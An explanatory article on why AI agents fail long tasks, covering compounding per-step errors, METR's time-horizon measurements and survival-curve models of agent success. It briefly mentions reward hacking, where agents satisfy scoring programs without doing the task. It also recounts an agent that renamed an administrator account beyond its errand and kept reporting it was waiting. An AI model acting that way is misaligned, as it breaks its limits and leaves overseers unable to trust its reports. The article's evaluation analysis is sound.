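# Why AI agents fail long tasks: how per-step errors compound and what low success rates show

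## How do small errors add up to failure on a long task?

An AI agent is a language model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, and so on until it stops. Agents write code, fill in forms and search the web, and many of these jobs take dozens or hundreds of actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on such work, uses its title phrase to mean that models that do very well at single steps often fail to finish long tasks reliably, even with a good harness. Simple arithmetic suggests why this gap exists. If many steps in a row have to go right, a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure overall.

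*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this pattern from a simulated software company. The agent had about five steps to complete: find a colleague, Alex Turner, in the company chat; send a message asking where a code repository was; read the answer; copy the repository; and start a server. It went wrong at the first step. Working from an administrator's account, it opened the user administration page and renamed that account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes without the agent having copied the repository.

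A step here is one unit of work within a task that a grader can judge right or wrong. End-to-end success is the share of runs in which the agent completes the whole task correctly without human help. The Alex Turner run counts as a failure, just like a run in which the agent did nothing. But it doesn't show that the agent was unable to copy a repository or start a server, because the agent never reached those steps.

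### The product rule

The step success rate, p, is the chance that the agent does a step correctly, given that it did the earlier ones correctly. If p is 0.95 at each of the errand's five steps, then out of 1,000 runs, about 950 are error-free after the first step, about 902 after the second, and about 774 after all five. Each step multiplies the number of error-free runs by 0.95, so the end-to-end success rate is 0.95 to the power 5, or about 77%. The general formula, p to the power n for a task of n steps, is called the product rule.

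Five steps at 95% still give respectable odds. The table shows what happens when the task grows.

| Step success rate (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 693 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would thus finish about 37% of 100-step tasks. For 50-step tasks, it would finish about 8% of them at 95% accuracy per step and about 0.5% of them at 90%.

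The last column comes from running the formula backwards. Fix the success rate s that the user will accept, set p to the power n equal to s, and take logarithms of both sides. The number of steps is then

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks manageable. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is nearly minus the error rate, so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the manageable task ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score from 99% to 99.9%, which most readers of a benchmark chart would take for a plateau. Each doubling of length also requires a smaller gain in p than the last. To have even odds of success, an agent must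 improve from 50% to 71% per step to go from one step to two, but only from 98.9% to 99.5% to go from 64 steps to 128.

The same algebra supports a more pessimistic reading. The LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a commenter who calls halving the error rate "a truly outstanding feat" that "merely doubles" the length of coherent output. The two readings differ over how hard it is to halve an error rate that is already small, which the formula does not address.

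The length of task an agent can complete also depends heavily on how much reliability the user demands. At p = 0.99, an agent can complete 69 steps with a 50% chance of success, but only about 22 with an 80% chance and just one with a 99% chance.

### Four assumptions

The product rule holds when every step is necessary, steps fail independently, the error rate stays constant, and no error is repaired. Any of these conditions can be false in a real task.

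If every step is necessary, there is no other way to complete the task and no mistake is harmless. In the office errand, a search of the company's files might have turned up the repository without Alex's help. If so, finding Alex wasn't necessary, and counting it as a necessary step makes the task look harder than it was.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact chance of completing a task if each rate is measured given that all earlier steps succeeded, even when the steps affect each other. Wang and colleagues write out this general form, with a separate failure chance at each step. But evaluators often measure each step in isolation and then multiply the results, which is justified only if the steps are independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limits when they are not. Success on the whole chain can be no higher than the success rate of the weakest step, and no lower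 than 1 minus the sum of all the error rates. For 100 steps at 99% each, those limits are 99% and zero. Success is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one error. Multiplying the rates gives 37%, although the average success rate per step is 99% in all three cases.

A constant error rate means that the steps are equally hard and that the agent is as reliable at step 90 as at step 2. If some steps are harder than others, the average success rate can give a misleading prediction. For example, suppose an agent always succeeds at 49 steps of a 50-step task and succeeds at the other step half the time. Its average step success rate is 99%, so the product rule predicts that it will finish the task 60.5% of the time, but it will finish only half the time. Reliability can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues found that the models they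 tested without step-by-step reasoning made more errors once their context included their own earlier errors.

The product rule assumes that errors are never repaired, and ordinary computer work breaks this assumption more visibly than the rule's others. An agent mistypes a command, reads the error message and types it again. Wang and colleagues show how much recovery can matter with a toy model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If contaminated runs never recover, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, as the product rule predicts. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are clean. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the error rate is 3% in both cases, so the difference comes from recovery.

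The product rule underestimates success when an agent can repair its errors or reach the goal by another route. Dependence between steps and uneven difficulty can make the true success rate higher or lower than the rule predicts, so the rule is best used as a baseline for comparison. On the 20-part chains in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), for instance, the rule gave GPT-5.5 a predicted pass rate of about 35%, but its actual rate was 72.7%, partly because the graders did not re-check every intermediate result.

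### From missiles to language models

The product rule is much older than AI agents. Engineers call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who applied it to the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser explained that if a machine works only when all its components work, its reliability is the product of theirs, so a machine with many parts can be unreliable even when each part is good.

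American missile engineers met the same problem a few years later. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. To hold failures of a 50-component missile to 5%, each component could fail only once in a thousand uses. One remedy was better parts. Another was to add backups so that a single failure would not disable the missile. Two guidance systems that each work 75% of the time, with one as a backup, together work 94% of the time. Carhart did not list repair as a remedy, since a missile can't be repaired in flight.

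In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the formula to language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, presented the argument on a slide. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e) to the power n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the flaw is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with a 1% error rate the chance of a correct text would fall to one half after about 70 tokens, and with 0.1% after about 700, roughly a page.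 LeCun was still making the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

LeCun's critics mostly disputed the assumption that errors are never corrected. In 2023 the writer Gwern, commenting under *Contra LeCun*, pointed to models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. Its chance of ending up right can therefore rise as the text gets longer, which a strict reading of the formula rules out.

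LeCun's defenders doubted that models would often repair their errors, because a model trained to imitate human text sees very few examples of its own kind of mistake, and even fewer of recovery from one. The commenter quoted in the post gave the example of a model writing chess commentary. The model writes that the queen has been captured when it has not, continues as if that were true, and drifts further from anything a chess book would contain. On this view, fixing the problem would require a collection of model errors and corrections larger than the internet, which is unlikely ever to exist. The post's reply was that a model may only need to learn to correct small deviations as they arise, which is a much smaller task.

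Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. LeCun's slide shows the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible texts. If an error means leaving that small tree for good, then repair is impossible by definition, and a slip that the model later corrects doesn't count as an error. The formula still holds, but e becomes the rate of errors the model never corrects, and the argument doesn't show that this rate is large. It can be very small. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long list of numbers to look up and add in a single reply, and it handled 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, that is about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, though the task was mostly repetition.

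The other assumptions have also been criticized. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject both independence and the constant rate. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, carry real risk, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, the risk of failure does too, and if that number stops growing, extra length adds almost no risk. They present this as a synthesis of other people's results and have not fitted it to data from a single benchmark. They also leave open how well it applies to an agent's steps.

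An agent that fails a long dangerous task may still be able to help someone do it, but evaluators sometimes take the failure as evidence that it can't. Sinha and colleagues, who were not studying dangerous tasks, warn that failures of execution on long tasks "should not be misinterpreted as the inability to reason". Under the product rule, an agent that does 95% of the steps correctly will fail a 50-step task more than nine times in ten, but a person who wants its help with only two or three of those steps will get a correct result on each one 95% of the time.

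## How is success on long tasks measured, and how long are the tasks agents now finish?

The product rule requires a count of steps, but for most real tasks, such as debugging a program, nobody can say in advance how many steps an agent will take. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. For each AI model, METR estimates a time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

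### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that a task usually gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than two and a half. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded.

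Next, METR connects the model to a harness and adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Each run ends when the agent stops or reaches a limit on time or tokens, and the scoring program marks it a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores where they find it.

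Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time. In its original form, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t),

where P is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when P is 50% and about 1.39 when P is 80%. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the amount of log-odds the agent loses each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to 0 gives the 50% horizon, log₂(t) = α/β. Setting it to 1.39 gives the 80% horizon, log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β. For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and a β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then one hour, and it should finish about 35% of ten-hour tasks.

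In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) defined the horizon as the amount of serial human labor an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with a five-hour horizon might work for an hour or less. The 50% is an average over different tasks. Among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at some and always failed at others.

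METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although many users would care about it most. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since even a perfect agent would fail them.

### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

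In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and made new estimates for 14 models. The table shows five of those estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
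| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

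The intervals grow because, by early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the models failed. It needs many such tasks to estimate the length at which an agent fails half the time. Of the 228 tasks, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

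METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is faster than most earlier estimates. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. Cotra guessed the same month that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would pass about 40 hours.

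The update also included tasks that require judgment and that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR did place Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, Faisal reports, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR can't yet plot a trend for these tasks, as it does for coding, because it has only a few of them.

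### Why agents do worse at work than on the benchmark

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often its agents complete tasks from its own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A benchmark horizon of a working week would suggest a much higher rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same β of 0.6 as in the earlier example should finish about 90% of three-hour tasks.

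Part of the gap comes from whose time each organization counts. METR times people who have never seen the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. An OpenAI researcher who estimates that a job would take three hours already knows the code and the earlier conversations about it. A newcomer might need much longer, so the same job would count as longer on METR's scale. But this difference would explain the whole gap only if the researcher were about 16 times as fast as the newcomer.

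The two organizations also measure success on different kinds of work. METR's main tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and METR acknowledges that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. Results also depend heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. An overall figure such as 46% therefore depends on the mix of jobs, and researchers can change that mix by giving agents harder work as the agents improve.

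Results at another organization also fell short of what benchmark scores might suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks such results undermine the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate their agents' horizons, meaning the length of real work task the agents complete 80% of the time. By Faisal's account, he got about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. By his estimate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times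 as long as OpenAI's. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Naam's ratios do not show that METR mismeasured anything, because the longer horizons in his comparison were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and an error in the conversion would carry over into the ratios.

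His choice of an 80% success rate also matters a great deal, because even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Critics of the post suggested that some of the workplace tasks were impossible. Suppose that nobody can do 15% of the tasks at every length. The agent from the earlier example, with horizons of five hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, would then have a 50% horizon of 3.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

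At success rates nearer 50%, OpenAI's figures look more like METR's trend. With a β of 0.6, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to about 1.75 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months. This calculation is rough and assumes that researchers handed over similar tasks in March and October, but it suggests that agents may be improving about as fast at work as on the benchmark, from a much lower starting point. Naam's argument is stronger against treating a horizon from METR's chart as the length of job a company can safely hand to an agent.

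### Human time and the number of steps

Per-step errors compound, and the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how many steps an agent will need. Khanal and colleagues (2026) found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. If each call had a 95% chance of being right and every call had to be right, the agent would finish 66% to 81% of the document tasks but only 28% to 46% of the software tasks. The difference would come entirely from the number of calls, but someone who saw only the human times might conclude that the agent was less accurate at software.

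The number of steps also differs between agents. METR explains that agents are faster than people partly because they take fewer actions. They look up fewer facts, and they often write a program in one attempt where a person would build and test it in pieces. If a new model needs half as many steps for the same job, its horizon can double with no change in its error rate per step. Its horizon can also double because it repairs more of its errors. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence that agents finish longer tasks, but it doesn't show by itself that their steps have become more accurate.

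A task can also take a person a long time because one step is hard. One engineer might spend an hour finding a fault that takes one line to fix, while another might spend an hour making 60 simple edits. Both tasks count as one hour, but the product rule would treat the first as nearly a single step and the second as 60.

METR also requires a long task to be one connected piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

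The product rule would still apply to the thousand problems if every answer had to be right. An agent with a 99% chance of solving each problem would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. But on average it would get 990 right, and the ten wrong answers would not affect the others. In the debugging task, an early mistake can make the later work useless. METR's definition therefore selects tasks in which an error can affect later steps, although it doesn't specify how often this happens.

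### How uncertain the horizons are

Changing the tasks alone can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Both new figures were within or close to the old confidence intervals, but together they made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The critical post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon noticeably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons, so gains on them may not carry over to other work.

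METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks with results from 26 models, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling. Their version also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fitting.

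Horizons within the flat stretch are hard to interpret. If a 30-minute task is barely harder than a 3-minute one, an agent succeeds at both about equally often, and a slight improvement can move its 50% point from one end of the stretch to the other. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects the early part of METR's chart most, including much of the climb from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their results make it harder to read equal distances on the chart as equal gains in ability.

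The human times are uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR discards, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

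The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon, so the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. For example, if METR's stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the chart would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without knowing who attempted which task, and has asked METR for the data.

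## Does success fall with task length as a fixed failure rate predicts?

A time horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length, such as a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks. Without further assumptions, a user can't work out from that point how often the agent will complete half-hour or week-long tasks. But if errors compound as in the product rule, the one point should be enough to predict the rest of the curve.

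### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compared this prediction with METR's data. He used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. Like METR, Ord measured time in the minutes a skilled person would need for the task. He proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, so each extra minute of human work adds about the same risk.

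Under a constant hazard rate, success falls exponentially with task length, like the amount of a radioactive substance over time:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which success falls to 50%, which is also METR's 50% horizon. The formula is the product rule with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to produce two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

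The model has one free parameter per agent, so an agent's 50% horizon determines its 80% horizon, which should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long. Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He also drew exponential curves over the success rates of six agents, and they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it is simpler, but he had not run a formal comparison and asked for one.

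He also tentatively suggested that agents fail because long tasks are chains of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. This would make success decline exponentially, and would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The point about recovery is weaker, because success would still decline exponentially if an agent promptly repaired nine out of ten of its errors at every stage of a task. The errors it missed would still occur at a constant rate, and the half-life would be ten times as long.

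Ord also used the model to explain why the horizons at different success rates grew at the same pace. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, halving it doubles every horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively, as they would if agents' hazard rates halved about every seven months.

### A hazard rate that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton re-analysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than Ord's:

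S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ is the task length at which success has fallen to about 37%. The parameter k describes how the hazard rate changes with length. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, each doubling of length lowers the hazard rate by about 24%, so an agent that completes half of its five-hour tasks would complete 35% of ten-hour tasks, where Ord's model predicts 25%.

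Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. On 4 February Ord gave up his hypothesis, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have convinced him. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. k had also hardly changed as models improved. Almost all the progress was in λ, which fits the earlier finding that the horizons lengthened together.

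The next table shows what this means for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with a β of 0.6, as in the earlier examples. (That β and k are both 0.6 here is a coincidence.)

| Curve | Success at 30 minutes | Success at 50 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | 93% | 0.1% | 1 hour 37 minutes | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
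| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 45 minutes | 16 seconds |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.6 | 88% | 12% | 1 hour | 1 minute 29 seconds |

An agent with a falling hazard rate does better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant hazard rate. Their horizons differ most at 99% success, where the horizon is 17 times as long under a constant rate as under k = 0.6. Suppose every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal reported from METR's latest update. The 99% horizon would reach five hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did if the hazard rate is constant, and about 37 months after if k is 0.6.

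The data don't rule out either the Weibull or the logistic curve. Ord reports that Hamilton found the logistic fitted slightly better, although its 99% horizon was 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord himself leaned slightly towards the Weibull, which he thought more plausible before considering the data. METR (2026) compared the curves in March by fitting each one with one family of similar tasks left out, then predicting the results on that family. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model.

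A few unexpected failures on short tasks can change the shape of these curves. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when some occur, the fit flattens the whole curve. Such failures can also push k below 1. If an agent fails 2% of tasks of any length, for instance by misreading instructions, its success rate starts at 98% and declines from there, which looks like a hazard rate that starts high and then drops.

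### Do people hold up better on long tasks?

The human k of 0.37 suggests that people cope with long tasks better than agents do. Ord had noticed this in 2025. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. If a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of five hours, a k of 0.37 predicts 20% success for the person at 50 hours, while a k of 0.6 predicts 6% for the agent. At half an hour, the person is predicted to do worse than the agent, with 74% success compared with 84%.

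Ord suggested that people may be better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that METR's human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, weaker people would account for most of the failures on short tasks and stronger people for most of the successes on long tasks, so the combined curve would flatten. METR adds that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Taken literally, a k of 0.37 with a five-hour horizon means that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that last a fifth of a second. That is hard to believe of skilled engineers, which suggests that the curve partly reflects how METR recruited and paid them.

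Comparisons that depend on the exact slope of the human curve are fragile for the same reason. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its curve crosses the human one, and finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing moves to 35.9 minutes, according to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The two curves are nearly parallel lines on METR's axes, so a small change in the slope of either one moves the crossing enormously.

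Ord expected Opus 4.5's k to be close to the human value, because the model had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. Hamilton instead estimated that its k was close to those of other agents and its λ was close to that of people. This also puzzled Ord, who suspected that there was too little data on any one model to say much.

### Why a falling rate need not mean a safer agent

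A k below 1 can arise even when nothing about the agent changes during a task, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first essay. So it doesn't necessarily mean that an agent that has survived the first hour has understood the task and is less likely to fail in the second. METR fits a separate curve to each model, so each curve mixes tasks of different difficulty but not models of different ability.

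Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard rate is constant within each type.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Constant rate with the same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% | 77% |
| 5 hours | 3% | 71% | 37% | 26% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 7% |

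The average success rate crosses 50% at 2.6 hours. Beyond that point it falls much more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve drawn through the averages at one hour and ten hours has a k of 0.62, close to what Hamilton found for real agents.

The difference matters to someone watching an agent work. In this example, a user who doesn't know which type of task the agent is doing should put the chance of failure in the first hour at 28%. If the agent makes no errors for five hours, the task is almost certainly an easy one, and the chance of failure in the next hour is under 9%. The estimate drops because the user has learned about the task. A user who knew from the start that the task was hard should still put the chance of failure in the next hour at 50%.

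METR's tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, although researchers disagree about how much. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this spread and recalculated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon as 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own estimates of the 80% horizons of recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's published ones. Many of the human completion times are guesses rather than measurements, and he suspected that Moss had counted errors in them as differences in difficulty.

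Zhao shows that we can infer little from the curve about what happens within a task. Any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. So could any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The same curves could also come from tasks in which the hazard rate rises as the agent works, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In Zhao's model, the fitted k is therefore only a lower limit on the k within a task, so a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a true k of 0.6, 1 or 2.

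### Longer tasks may also be harder

Ord's model and the mixture both treat a long task as a short one with more of the same work added. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead assumes that a task with more subtasks is more likely to contain a very hard one, and that only the hardest subtask matters. A Bradley–Terry score rates competitors by their wins and losses, similar to an Elo rating in chess. Here the competitors are the agent and the task, and longer tasks are stronger opponents.

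Hilton's toy model works like a lottery. The task draws a random number for each of its subtasks, and the agent draws a number of its own for each unit of its ability. The agent succeeds if it holds the highest number of all. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so if the agent makes a draws and the task makes b, the agent succeeds with probability a/(a + b). If b is proportional to the task's length, this becomes

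S(t) = h/(h + t)

where h is again the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. An agent with a five-hour horizon would complete a third of ten-hour tasks and 9% of 50-hour tasks.

Hilton's model is METR's logistic curve with the slope fixed in advance, so like Ord's model it has only one free number per agent. It predicts that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is almost exactly what Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also predicts a β of 0.69 for every agent. Hilton found values between 0.49 and 0.78 for 14 AI models, most of them slightly below the prediction, and 0.39 for people. He argued that errors in the human task times would flatten the curves and lower β. METR's finding that one shared slope predicts best also fits his model. Some newer AI models fit it less well. Zhao's estimates imply a β of about 0.46 for GPT-5.2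 and 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR also has the fewest sufficiently hard tasks for these models.

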